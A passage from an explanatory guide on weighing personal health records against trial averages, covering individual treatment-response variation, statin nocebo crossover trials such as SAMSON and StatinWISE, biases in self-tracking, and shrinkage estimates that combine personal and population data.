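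Hayes, Alhulaefi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate*, used the same approach on a much smaller scale. Fifteen healthy young men drank concentrated beetroot juice on four mornings, usually about a week apart. Two of the drinks were rich in nitrate, which the body can use to widen blood vessels, and two were placebos containing almost none. Compared with the placebo, the nitrate-rich juice lowered systolic pressure by an average of 7 mm Hg after two and a half hours.

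Hayes and colleagues estimated τ in two ways. A statistical model of all the visits gave 7 mm Hg (95% confidence interval 3 to 9). They also treated each man as a separate small trial and combined the 15 trials in a meta-analysis, which also gave 7 mm Hg (5 to 12). If individual effects are normally distributed, a τ as large as the average effect means that about one man in six would get no reduction.

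The men's first and second responses correlated at 0.55 to 0.91 for systolic pressure and for blood nitrate and nitrite. The corresponding figure in the woman's case is 0.2, so one comparison was a much better guide to a man's response in this trial than her log is to hers. However, these correlations are imprecise because the trial had only 15 participants, and the researchers found no clear variation in diastolic pressure. They also tested only single doses, whose effect may differ from that of drinking the juice for months.

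### Whether measured traits predict who benefits

Even when people respond differently, an advisor can use those differences to advise someone who hasn't tried anything yet only if a measurable trait predicts who will benefit. Such predictions can fail in independent trials, as they did for the schizophrenia models mentioned earlier. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) trained these models to predict which of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks, using 217 variables from five trials, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct predictions for patients who did and did not reach remission, so guessing would score 0.50.

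| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients who supplied its training data | 0.72 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Only three of the 20 pairings between different trials beat chance. But the 0.72 came from testing the models on the same patients used to train them, and about two-thirds of the drop occurred when the models were tested on new patients from the original trial.

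Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed because patients differed too much between trials, the trials didn't collect the right data, or outcomes depend heavily on local context. The failure does not show that patients respond alike, because the models predicted outcomes, which depend on much besides the drug. Norbury and Seymour (2018) point out in *Response heterogeneity* that psychiatric researchers often train models to predict "responders" using only the treated group. Such a model learns from chance fluctuations and natural recovery as well as from the drug's effect.

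An advisor should distrust any claim that a blood test or a personality type shows which option suits someone, unless researchers have tested the prediction on people outside the original study.

### The dispute over averages

Researchers disagree about how far to trust an average. Kravitz, Duan and Braslow argued in 2004 that an average can hide large benefits for some patients, little benefit for many and harm to a few. In their view, patients differ in their risk without treatment, their responsiveness, their vulnerability to side effects and what they value. Konigorski and colleagues cite them in arguing that population estimates predict individual responses poorly when people differ substantially.

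Senn doubts that anyone has often shown people to differ substantially in their response to treatment. In *Mastering variation*, Senn (2014) told fellow statisticians of personal response, "The truth is that nobody knows". A later paper, also titled *Mastering variation* (2016), concludes that the common belief in a strong personal element lacks sound statistical evidence, and suggests that making medical practice more consistent might improve health as much as personalizing it would. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of published two-arm trials, found that in most of them treatment hardly changed the spread of results or reduced it.

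Part of this dispute is about what counts as a difference in response. If a drug prevents a quarter of strokes in every group, it prevents 10 strokes per 200 people whose risk is 20%, but only 1 per 200 people whose risk is 2%. The absolute benefit varies tenfold even though the relative effect is the same. The review of two-arm trials also acknowledges that patients with identical effects may reasonably make different choices because they weigh harms and costs differently. These are good reasons to give people different advice, but they don't make the woman's −6 any more believable, because that figure concerns only how her blood pressure responds.

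How much people differ in their response depends on the treatments being compared. PHYSIC is the kind of trial Senn had asked for, and its results support Kravitz's view for lisinopril against amlodipine and Senn's for lisinopril against candesartan. Comparable evidence would be hard to get for antidepressants because, as Munkholm and colleagues explain, symptoms fluctuate, the drugs take weeks to work, and withdrawal effects can spill over into the next treatment period. Without such trials, a moderate τ remains possible, but an advisor who assumed a large τ for every treatment would often mistake noise for a personal difference.

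### Choosing a value of τ

The best source for τ is a replicate crossover trial that compared the same options, measured the same outcome and enrolled people like the person asking. A set of N-of-1 trials in different people can also supply it. *Understanding variation in sets of N-of-1 trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) shows that analyses designed for different purposes can give quite different results, so the advisor should check that the analysis was meant to estimate τ. The uncertainty range matters as much as the estimate, especially after a trial as small as the beetroot study.

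If A is an ACE inhibitor and B a calcium channel blocker, as in the coverage check, PHYSIC closely matches the woman's question. We can roughly estimate τ from its modeled gain of 4.4. When two drugs are equally good on average, giving each person the better one gains about 0.4τ over a fixed choice, so that gain would imply a τ of 11. With four drugs whose effects vary independently, a τ of about 6 would produce the same gain, because there are more drugs to choose from. PHYSIC's drugs behaved partly like two pairs, so the true τ probably lies between 6 and 11. The τ of 5 in the six-person table is therefore a cautious value for her. But PHYSIC excluded regular users of anti-inflammatory painkillers, so if she takes naproxen, this range comes from people who differ from her in that respect.

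Often the only evidence is an ordinary two-arm trial. Suppose exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks among students who revise as usual and 10.5 among those who use a new method. If ρ is zero, τ is the square root of 10.5² − 10², or about 3.2 marks. Chance could easily produce such a small difference between the standard deviations, so the advisor should repeat the calculation with the highest plausible ratio between them and treat the resulting τ as an upper limit. If the method probably helps weaker students most, ρ is negative and the limit should be higher.

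For many treatments and most everyday choices, nobody has measured τ at all. Setting it to zero may look cautious, but it would make every personal record worthless, however long or careful. A very large τ would let one bad month outweigh every trial. A more sensible approach is to ask how many people could plausibly do better on the option that loses on average. If A's average advantage is 4 mm Hg and individual effects are normally distributed, the answers correspond to these values:

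| τ (mm Hg) | Share of people who do better on B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 34% |

A reasonable guess may be 2% for two drugs that work the same way, but a fifth or even a third is believable for options that work quite differently.

The advisor should then try both a low and a high value. If they lead to the same recommendation, the missing figure does not matter. For the woman it does matter, because once the advisor combines her log with the trial average, a τ of 5 still favors A and a τ of 10 slightly favors B. The advisor could tell her:

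> Your log suggests B is better for you, but it contains only one comparison. B may be slightly better for you if people differ a lot in which of these drugs suits them, but A is still the better choice if they differ less. Research hasn't established how much they differ, so I can't give you a confident answer from this log alone.

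## Judging what a personal record shows

How much the woman's log should count depends on its quality and on how much people differ. Repeating the comparison would reduce the error from ordinary variation between months, but more readings of the same kind won't remove errors that push the record in one direction. To judge how large those errors might be, the advisor needs to know how she made the record.

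### How a record can mislead

Regression to the mean affects symptoms as well as blood pressure readings, since people often seek help when they feel worst, as *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* points out. Suppose someone's knee pain averages 4 out of 10, and about half of any departure from that average lasts into the following week. After a week at 8, we should expect a week at 6. If they start a supplement between the two, it will seem to have taken 2 points off the pain. Some researchers think regression to the mean explains most of the improvement that people wrongly credit to the placebo effect, according to *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?*

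Expectation can make people feel better or worse. In the nocebo effect, taking a treatment and expecting harm causes symptoms that the active ingredient does not. These symptoms are real, and *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) compares them to the sweating and palpitations of someone facing an armed robber.

Other changes that happen at the same time can also favor one option. In the woman's case, warmer spring weather probably favored B, because blood pressure tends to be lower when it is warm. The next section shows how to allow for such a bias in the formula.

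Memory also introduces error. Someone who believes that cheese gives them migraines is more likely to remember the migraines that followed cheese than the times they ate cheese without getting one, or the migraines they had without eating cheese.

Switching to a new measuring device can change the readings even when the person's health hasn't changed. If the woman had replaced her cuff in April with one that reads 5 mm Hg lower, the new cuff would explain most of her result. She could measure with both cuffs for a week or two and subtract the difference between them from her result. A software update to a watch can have the same effect as a new cuff, which matters for the chatbots discussed later that read Apple Watch data.

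### Grades of personal evidence

The table ranks five kinds of record from weakest to strongest. Chance affects all of them, and only more comparisons will reduce it.

| Record | Error it removes or reduces | Main errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One remembered episode | None | All of those above |
| Daily diary | Selective memory | Regression to the mean, expectation, coincident changes, new devices |
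| Repeated stopping and restarting | One-off coincidences, including a single change of device | Regression to the mean, expectation |
| Randomized alternation | Regression to the mean, and changes that could line up with the switches | Expectation |
| Blinded randomized alternation | Different expectations about the options | Effects that carry over from one period to the next |

The woman's log is a diary with a single switch, so it belongs near the bottom.

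Repeatedly stopping and restarting a treatment often gives weaker evidence than it seems to. People usually stop a treatment when they feel bad and restart it when they feel well. With the knee pain above, someone who stops a tablet after a week at 8 can expect a 6, and someone who restarts it after a week at 1 can expect a 2.5. So the pain tends to fall after each stop and rise after each restart, even if the tablet does nothing. Five rounds would make the person much more confident but would not correct this error in the record.

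A schedule fixed in advance prevents this error, because the person no longer chooses when to switch. Randomizing the order also makes it unlikely that a recurring event, such as a monthly deadline at work, will keep coinciding with the same option.

Doctors already give more weight to symptoms that return when a patient restarts a drug than to symptoms that improve when the patient stops it. The Naranjo scale is a ten-question checklist for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. As reproduced in *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines*, it gives one point if the reaction improved after stopping the drug and two if it came back after restarting. It subtracts a point if a placebo brought the reaction back. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes recurrence on restarting as one of the strongest types of evidence in drug safety, but would count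 it only for reactions with a confirmed diagnosis. This restriction matters because expecting a reaction can bring back an ache much more easily than an abnormal liver test result.

Even a planned restart can mislead if some of the drug from before the break is still in the body. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression returned when the dose was raised again after a two-week break. The body takes about a week to clear half of the drug, so roughly a quarter of the earlier amount remained. The paper therefore calls the restart "supportive rather than confirmatory".

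### The SAMSON trial

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and strokes, but many people stop taking them because of muscle pain or other symptoms. In *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) tested whether the statin itself caused these symptoms. Their trial, SAMSON, enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Most had tried at least two statins.

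Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four contained 20 mg atorvastatin tablets, four contained identical-looking placebos and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms every day in a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. They could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill, and 49 of the 60 completed the year.

| Month | Mean symptom score | 95% confidence interval |
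|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 12.1 to 18.7 |
| Statin | 16.3 | 13.0 to 19.6 |

Participants clearly felt worse on either tablet than on none. The gap of 0.9 between statin and placebo was small enough for chance to explain (P = 0.39). The investigators summarized these scores with a nocebo ratio, which divides the extra symptoms on placebo by the extra symptoms on the statin:

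nocebo ratio = (15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

The reported value was 0.90, meaning that placebo tablets reproduced, on average, about 90% of the extra symptoms that participants had on statin tablets. The averages can't show who had the remaining tenth, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the participants had only a nocebo effect.

The empty bottles were needed to tell whether the similar scores on statin and placebo came from aches that the participants had all the time. Some did have such aches, including one participant who had intense symptoms in statin, placebo and empty-bottle months alike. Another, who had previously abandoned two statin regimens, had almost no symptoms all year.

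### Why relief on stopping did not identify the cause

Quick relief after stopping a drug does not prove that the drug caused the symptoms. In SAMSON, symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when participants stopped the statin and 60% of those when they stopped the placebo. Neither the intensity of symptoms on starting a tablet nor the size of the relief on stopping it predicted whether it was the statin or the placebo. Participants cut short 21.6% of statin months and 17.2% of placebo months, a difference that could be due to chance.

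The relief was good evidence that taking tablets had caused the symptoms, but it couldn't show that the statin was responsible, because someone who stops a tablet also stops expecting harm from it. Careful repetition would not have solved this problem. A participant might have felt ill in all eight tablet months and well in the four months without tablets. If they had compared only statin months with empty months, and known which was which, they would reasonably but wrongly have concluded that they couldn't tolerate statins.

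### Why the individual ratios were unusable

Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each participant by dividing the increase in symptoms on placebo by the increase on statins, both compared with no tablets. They assumed that everyone would have many more symptoms on statins than on no tablets, but some participants had about the same or fewer. If someone averages 10 on a 100-point symptom scale with no tablets, 11 on the statin and 20 on placebo, their ratio is 10 / 1, or 10. If their statin score were 2 points lower, the ratio would be −10, and both values are absurd.

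The individual ratios gave an overall figure of 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, so an independent statistician recommended pooling the scores before calculating the ratio. An advisor can avoid the same problem by comparing a person's results in units such as points or mm Hg, instead of dividing one small difference by another.

### What participants did with their results

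Participants saw their own results and discussed them with a doctor and a nurse. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again. Ten of those 30 had stopped tablets early during the trial because of intolerable side effects.

SAMSON had no comparison group that received ordinary medical advice, so we can't tell how many participants would have restarted statins without the experiment. *Unblinded and Blinded N-of-1 Trials Versus Usual Care* (2022) reports a trial that included such a group, among patients who had stopped or declined statins. Statins were restarted by 20% of those who got ordinary advice and 45% of those offered a six-month experiment on themselves. There was no evidence that blinding changed the restart rate, but with fewer than 40 people in each group, the trial could have missed a sizable difference. An open experiment may well persuade as many people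 to try again, but it can't show whether their symptoms come from the drug or from expecting side effects.

A larger sample should come from NISONE, a Dutch trial that compares blinded personal trials with usual care. It began enrolling in April 2025, has places for 249 patients and will follow them for four years (Mijnster, Roeters van Lennep and colleagues, 2026, *N=1-studies In Statin-intolerance; Objectifying Nocebo Effects (NISONE)*).

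### StatinWISE

*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports StatinWISE, a second British trial that reached a similar average result with a different design. It enrolled 200 people who had stopped statins because of muscle symptoms or were considering stopping. Each was to take 20 mg of atorvastatin for three two-month periods and placebo for three, in random order and double-blind. Participants scored their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 on the last seven days of each period, so that effects from the previous period had time to fade.

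The 151 people who gave scores for both tablets averaged 0.11 points lower on the statin (95% confidence interval 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher). Participants could report online, on paper or by telephone, and those who telephoned gave a number without seeing the visual scale. This difference could have acted like a change of measuring device, but the investigators checked and found no evidence that it altered the effect.

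StatinWISE had no months without tablets, so it could not separate the nocebo effect from everyday aches. Also, 86 of the 200 participants did not finish, although similar numbers withdrew during statin periods (34) and placebo periods (39).

Of the 113 participants who finished and discussed their results, 17 had averaged at least one point worse on the statin. The investigators told these 17 that statins might be contributing to their symptoms. Some of them probably reached that difference by chance, since each had only three periods on each tablet. Nine of the 17 planned to take statins again, perhaps because they thought the protection was worth some discomfort.

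### Intolerance that an average can hide

Neither trial rules out true intolerance in some people. If 6 of SAMSON's 60 participants had felt 9 points worse on the statin than on placebo, and the other 54 had felt no difference, the average gap would have been the 0.9 points that the trial found. Howard, Wood and Francis suggest that participant 43 may have had a true drug effect. Other cases remain open, such as participant 40, who had marked symptoms in two statin months and withdrew before trying a placebo month.

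The physician Paul Thompson makes a broader objection in *Do N-of-1 Studies Prove Statin Muscle Complaints are Bogus?* He argues that these trials mostly enrolled people whose symptoms did not come from statins, so they cannot show that statins never cause such symptoms. He points to GAUSS-3, a trial that gave 491 people with earlier muscle complaints one period on atorvastatin and one on placebo. Of these, 42.6% had pain only on the statin and 26.5% only on placebo.

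Thompson counts all 42.6% as verified cases, which is probably too many. If 26.5% of people had pain only on placebo because their aches come and go, roughly as many should have had pain only on the statin for the same reason. The difference, about 16 percentage points, is a better estimate of how many had pain because of the drug.

*Intolerance upon statin rechallenge* (Kraut, Wierenga and colleagues, 2023) pooled blinded trials, including SAMSON, StatinWISE and GAUSS-3, in people who had previously had trouble with statins. Intolerance occurred in 36% of people on statins and 26% on placebo, even though average symptom scores differed by only about 1 point out of 100. Intolerance usually meant stopping the tablets or leaving the trial. By this count, the drug itself accounts for 10 of every 36 cases on statins, or a little over a quarter.

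The share is much smaller among people who haven't had trouble before. In *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*, Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022) combined 19 large blinded trials with 123,940 participants and calculated that the drug caused only about one in 15 of the reports of muscle pain or weakness that people on statins made in the first year. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Reith and colleagues counted any report of pain or weakness. Still, the difference suggests that the statin is more likely to be the cause in people who have given up statins before, although other causes remain more likely than the statin. An advisor who told such a person that the statin couldn't be to blame would overstate the evidence.

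### Trying many remedies

A careful record can still mislead if it was picked as the best of many. Suppose someone who sleeps badly tries ten useless remedies and tests each at the 5% level, so each has a 5% chance of seeming to work. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Most people use looser standards. If each useless remedy has a 20% chance of seeming to work, the chance of at least one false success rises to 89%. Someone who tries one remedy but looks for an improvement in ten different outcomes has a similar problem.

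Researchers correct for this when they test many outcomes. In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) examined 66 possible side effects other than muscle symptoms and diabetes. At the usual 5% significance level, about three would have looked significant by chance even if statins caused none of them. After a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, four remained significant: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in urine, and swelling. The trials did not support the labels' warnings about memory problems, depression or disturbed sleep.

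An individual can correct for this by retesting the remedy that seemed to work. The chance that any of the ten useless remedies would pass two separate tests at the 5% level is only about 2.5%. An advisor should ask what else the person tried before finding that remedy, since people rarely mention the failures.

### What a clean record cannot show

A long record without harm is weak evidence about the risk of rare events. Suppose a man has cycled without a helmet for 30 years and has never had a serious head injury. If his yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a record is 0.999³⁰, or 97%. If it is 1 in 200, the chance is still 86%. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only 53%. Even with a yearly risk of 1 in 20, about one person in five would get through 30 years unharmed. Those who are seriously injured are also less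 likely to be alive to describe their experience.

The same is true of a drug's rare harms. Reith and colleagues put the risk of rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle, at two or three cases a year per 100,000 people taking a statin. Ten comfortable years on a statin are good evidence that it doesn't give someone daily aches, but almost no evidence about their risk of rhabdomyolysis, because even a person with ten times the usual risk would have a 99.7% chance of avoiding it for that long.

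When harm is delayed, a record may look clean even though the damage has begun. Statins can trigger an autoimmune disease that destroys muscle, in about two people per million each year. Its symptoms may appear months after someone stops the drug (Jeeyavudeen, Pappachan and Arunagirinathan, 2022, *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity*). Risk can also grow with exposure, as it does with smoking, so 30 healthy years don't show that the next ten will be safe.

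Benefits can be rare and delayed too. The woman's main reason for lowering her blood pressure is to prevent a stroke or heart attack, and her log can't show whether either drug will do that for her. It can help her compare her readings on A and B, but the evidence linking those readings to strokes has to come from studies of many people.

### When one event is enough

A single event can be strong evidence if it would hardly ever happen without the suspected cause. Suppose a man takes a penicillin tablet and within 20 minutes has hives, a swollen throat and trouble breathing, all of which an ambulance crew records. Regression to the mean doesn't explain a sudden reaction in a healthy person, and expectation doesn't easily explain swelling that other people can see.

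Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 5,000 has this allergy, that half of them react to any given dose, and that one person in a million would have the same reaction within that hour for another reason. When someone does react, the allergy is then about 100 times as likely as coincidence to be the cause. One episode of muscle pain on a statin is much weaker evidence that the drug is the cause, because muscle pain is common in people who take no drug.

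Avoiding penicillin is also safer, because doctors can usually prescribe a different antibiotic, whereas another reaction could kill him. Under the World Health Organization's criteria, as given in *Natural and iatrogenic ocular manifestations of rheumatoid arthritis*, doctors can classify a drug reaction as certain and need to repeat the exposure only "if necessary".

Repeating the exposure can do serious harm. *Correlation versus Causation?* examined reports of liver problems in people taking the painkiller flupirtine. In 14 cases, patients took the drug again, mostly without medical supervision, and the outcome was known. The problem came back or got worse in 13 of them. That proportion may be too high, because people who took the drug again without trouble had less reason to report it. Still, these cases are a good reason not to suggest testing a suspected cause at home after a serious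 reaction.

A vague memory of a childhood rash is much weaker evidence of a penicillin allergy, because infections often cause rashes too. An advisor could suggest seeing an allergist, who can test for the allergy safely, and avoiding penicillin until then.

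## Combining the personal record with the population average

By now the advisor has a trial average, a plausible range for τ and a fair idea of how far to trust the woman's log. It still has to turn them into one estimate of A's advantage in her. The standard method is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for one person toward the population average, and pulls harder when the personal record is short or noisy:

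estimate = w × personal mean + (1 − w) × population mean

The personal mean is the average result in her log. The personal weight, w, is the log's share of the estimate, from 0 to 1. *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles* (Senn, 2024) gives the same formula. Senn admits that using other people's results to estimate one person's effect may seem odd, but points out that doctors do this whenever they rely on a trial.

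### Deriving the weight

Both means are wrong for the woman to some extent. The personal mean is off by whatever noise remains after averaging n comparisons, and that noise has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of σ²/n. The population mean is off by however much she differs from the average person, which has a variance of τ². The combined estimate contains a share w of the first error and a share 1 − w of the second. If the two errors are unrelated, its expected squared error is

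w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

Raising w increases the first part and reduces the second. The total is smallest when a slight increase in w adds as much to one part as it takes from the other, which happens when w × σ²/n equals (1 − w) × τ². Solving for w gives

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The remaining squared error is (1 − w) × τ², and its square root is the standard deviation of the advisor's uncertainty about her individual effect.

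*Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* (Schmid and Yang, 2022) derives the same weights from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief with new data. The spread of effects in the population is the starting belief about a new person, and her log updates it. If both follow a normal distribution, each gets a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance.

For a single comparison, w equals the correlation between people's first and second results in a replicate crossover trial. With a τ of 5 and a σ of 10, that correlation is 0.2, so one comparison should get a fifth of the weight. In the beetroot juice trial, the correlations were at least 0.55, so one comparison should get more than half.

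### How the answer changes as the log grows

In the opening case, the trials give A an advantage of +4, and the woman's one comparison gives −6. If τ is 5 and σ is 10, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 4 = +2, so A remains the better choice. If τ is 10 instead, w is 0.5 and the estimate is −1, which slightly favors B.

A closer contest shows more clearly what a longer log would add. Suppose that the trials favor A by only 2 mm Hg, perhaps because the advisor uses the average for people with mildly raised pressure. Let τ be 4 and σ be 8. These numbers are invented, like the others in her case. If her log keeps favoring B by an average of 6, the estimates are as follows:

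| Comparisons in the log | Personal weight | Estimated advantage of A (mm Hg) | Chance that B is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | +0.4 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.7 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.50 | −2.0 | 76% |
| 8 | 0.67 | −3.3 | 93% |

After one comparison, A is still slightly ahead, but a second with the same result would be enough to favor B. The best guess for that second comparison is +0.4, not another −6, so her average will probably move back toward A as the log grows. If it stays near −6, that is evidence for B.

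The answer depends heavily on τ. If τ were 1, as it might be for two very similar drugs, she would need to log 22 comparisons with the same average before the combined estimate favored B. At a month on each drug, that would take nearly four years.

The 76% in the table is the chance that B is better for her on average. The chance that her next single comparison will favor B is only 59%, because the noise in a single comparison is not averaged out. An advisor that recommends B should tell her this, or she may conclude from one bad month that the advice was wrong.

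Shrinkage can be strong even after several comparisons. Araujo and colleagues simulated an asthma trial in which 12 patients compared two drugs three times each, measured by how much air they could breathe out in one second. One patient's own results favored the second drug by 50 mL, while the average for all 12 was 189 mL. The combined estimate for that patient was 163 mL, which implies a weight of about 0.18 on the patient's own results. Combining the data halved the standard error of each patient's estimate, from 89 to 45 mL. Araujo and colleagues warn that the smaller figure is approximate but consider most of the improvement real.

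### What the formula assumes

The formula and the probabilities in the table depend on five assumptions:

1. Apart from her log, the advisor knows nothing that would place the woman above or below the average of the group it uses. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
2. Individual effects in that group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ.
3. The noise also follows a normal distribution, with the same σ in every comparison, and the noise in one comparison is unrelated to the noise in the next.
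4. Her individual effect stays the same throughout, and nothing besides noise distorts the log or the trial average.
5. The advisor knows the population mean, τ and σ.

Exchangeability is easy to violate. Schmid and Yang illustrate their methods with PRODUCE, a set of N-of-1 trials in which 54 children with inflammatory bowel disease were to alternate between two special diets. Both diets almost certainly reduced pain compared with the usual diet among children who finished all four periods, but neither did among those who withdrew early. If an advisor pulled the estimate for a child who withdrew toward the average for those who finished, it would exaggerate the benefit. It should instead use the average of a group that matches the person, but choosing that group raises the reference class problem again.

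A log contains less information than its length suggests when its errors are correlated. If the noise in neighboring comparisons has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because stress at work lasts for months, four comparisons carry only about as much information as two independent ones. In the example above, w would be 0.33 instead of 0.50. Schmid and Yang show how to add such a correlation to the model, along with a steady trend or a carryover effect from the previous treatment. But they caution that a single person who switches only a few times provides too little data to estimate carryover well.

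Nobody knows τ and σ exactly. Someone with three comparisons could estimate σ from their own results, but Senn calculates that a 95% interval would then have to extend 4.3 standard errors on each side of the mean, compared with 2.1 if σ were estimated from all the patients in the simulated asthma trial. An advisor should therefore usually estimate σ from studies of other people.

Senn also warns against confusing two measures of variation when borrowing σ from other studies. Many studies report how much single measurements vary within a person, whereas σ describes how much the difference between two measurements varies. For PHYSIC, these figures were about 12 and 17 mm Hg. With a τ of 5, an advisor that mistakenly used 12 would give one comparison a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.08.

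### Allowing for poor coverage and biased records

The woman's case probably breaks the fourth assumption in two ways. She takes naproxen and trial participants did not, and her log has all the weaknesses of a diary with a single switch. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) showed how to adjust for both sorts of problem when combining studies. They separate internal bias, which comes from a lack of rigor, from external bias, which arises when a study's patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question. Each bias has an expected size, which shifts the study's result, and an uncertainty, which reduces the weight that result gets.

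Here external bias mainly affects the trials, and internal bias the woman's log. Let v be the standard deviation of the uncertainty from poor coverage, and b that of the uncertainty from any bias in her log that repetition does not remove. If both biases are zero on average and unrelated to everything else, their variances simply add to the ones already in the formula:

w = (τ² + v²) / (τ² + v² + σ²/n + b²)

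Suppose that b is 4 and v is 0, with τ still at 4. As the woman's blood pressure log gets longer, σ²/n approaches zero but b² stays at 16, so the log's weight, w, can never exceed 16 / (16 + 16), or 0.50. Only a better design, such as blinding, would raise that limit.

Now suppose that v is 4 and b is 0. A single comparison gets a weight of 32 / (32 + 64), or 0.33, and the estimate becomes −0.7. One comparison is now enough to favor B because the trials are a less reliable guide to her, even though the log is no better than before.

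If the advisor can guess the direction of a bias, it should correct for that before weighting. Warm spring weather probably made B look better in her log than it really was. If the advisor thinks this effect was about 2 mm Hg, give or take 2, it should change the log's result from −6 to −4 and set b to 2. With v at 0, the estimate after one comparison is then +0.9 instead of +0.4. Similarly, if naproxen probably reduces A's advantage by 2 mm Hg, the advisor should lower the population mean from 2 to 0.

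The data needed to calculate v or b rarely exist. Turner and colleagues asked experts to mark ranges on a scale, and an advisor can estimate v and b in a similar way. For example, setting b to 4 means assuming about a two-in-three chance that the bias is smaller than 4 mm Hg. In Turner and colleagues' main example, a review of antibody injections for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, the adjustments moved the combined estimate by only about 10% but almost tripled its variance.

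*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that weights studies by design alone, giving randomized trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. The cap on a long log has the same form, so the cap of 0.50 treats the log like a registry study. If the advisor treated it like a case series instead, b would be 8 and the estimate would favor A no matter how long the log continued to average −6. These weights are judgments, so the advisor should try several values of b and tell the woman if the recommendation changes.

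Adding variances also doesn't suit every bias. Turner and colleagues treat the bias from a difference in dose as proportional to the effect, so the advisor would have to allow for the woman's half dose of A by scaling up A's effect instead of adding a fixed amount.

### A planning forecast

The same formula works for forecasts. Suppose a freelance designer wants to know how far a website project will overrun her estimate. Similar projects by other people overran by 40% on average, but her last six averaged 10%. The standard deviation of designers' long-run averages is 15 percentage points (τ), and the standard deviation of one designer's projects around their own average is 30 percentage points (σ). These figures are also invented.

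The personal weight is 225 / (225 + 900/6), or 0.60, so the forecast is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40, or 22%. If she first estimated 50 days, she should expect the work to take 61. With only one past project, the personal weight would be 0.20 and the forecast 34%.

Her record gets more weight here than the woman's log does, mainly because it covers six projects. But the advisor should ask how she chose those six. If she left out a project that a client canceled after months of delay, her average is too low. The new job may also be larger than any she has done, which would make her past projects a less reliable guide. Setting b to 15 to account for the difference in size reduces w to 0.38 and raises the forecast to 29%.

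A forecast of a 22% overrun is also a poor basis for a promise. If overruns follow a normal distribution, she has about an even chance of exceeding it. Individual projects vary so much that she would have to allow for an overrun of nearly 50% to have an 80% chance of finishing on time. Even that may be too little, because real overruns tend to include a few very large ones.

### When people fall into distinct types

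The normal model assumes that most people respond close to the average and that responses become steadily rarer the further they are from it. It fits poorly when a few people differ sharply from everyone else, for example because they lack an enzyme that breaks down a drug. Araujo and colleagues mention, as an alternative, a model with a finite number of groups.

Suppose that 95% of people do better on A by 3 mm Hg and the other 5%, the rare type, do better on B by 17 mm Hg. A's average advantage is then 2 and τ is about 4.4, similar to the figures in the woman's case. If σ is 8, a single comparison that favored B by 16.6 would be 20 times as likely in someone of the rare type as in anyone else. The odds of being the rare type start at 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 20 gives 100 to 95, a probability of about 51%.

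The normal model would combine the same result with the average and estimate that B is better by 2.3, but nobody in this population has that effect. The person's real advantage on B is either 17 or −3, with about equal probability. An advisor that knew about the two types would recommend repeating the comparison, because a second result like the first would raise the probability of the rare type to about 95%.

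The two models can also lead to different choices. After four comparisons with an average of −6, B is the better choice under the normal model, but A is better under the two-type model, which gives only a 1.5% chance of the rare type. An average of −6 would be quite surprising for either type, so the advisor should doubt that there are only two types.

An advisor should consider distinct types when there is a known mechanism for them or when earlier studies found clusters of unusual results. Without such evidence, the advisor can easily invent a rare type to explain every surprising record. Whether the record then seems convincing depends almost entirely on how common the advisor assumes that type to be. If the type affected 1 person in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20, the same evidence would raise its probability to only 2%.

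### Broken legs and other exceptions

Sometimes an advisor knows a fact about a person that makes any average a poor guide. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in a 1954 book. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the movies tonight, but we have just learned that he has broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, even if nobody has studied how broken legs affect moviegoing.

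Overriding the statistics whenever someone's situation seems special usually goes badly, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl explain in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993). They counted nearly 140 comparisons of expert judgment with simple statistical rules, and with few exceptions the rules did at least as well. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania, interviewers' ratings had almost no relationship with what prisoners did after release (the highest correlation was 0.06). A formula based on the type of offense, the number of convictions and violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still modest.

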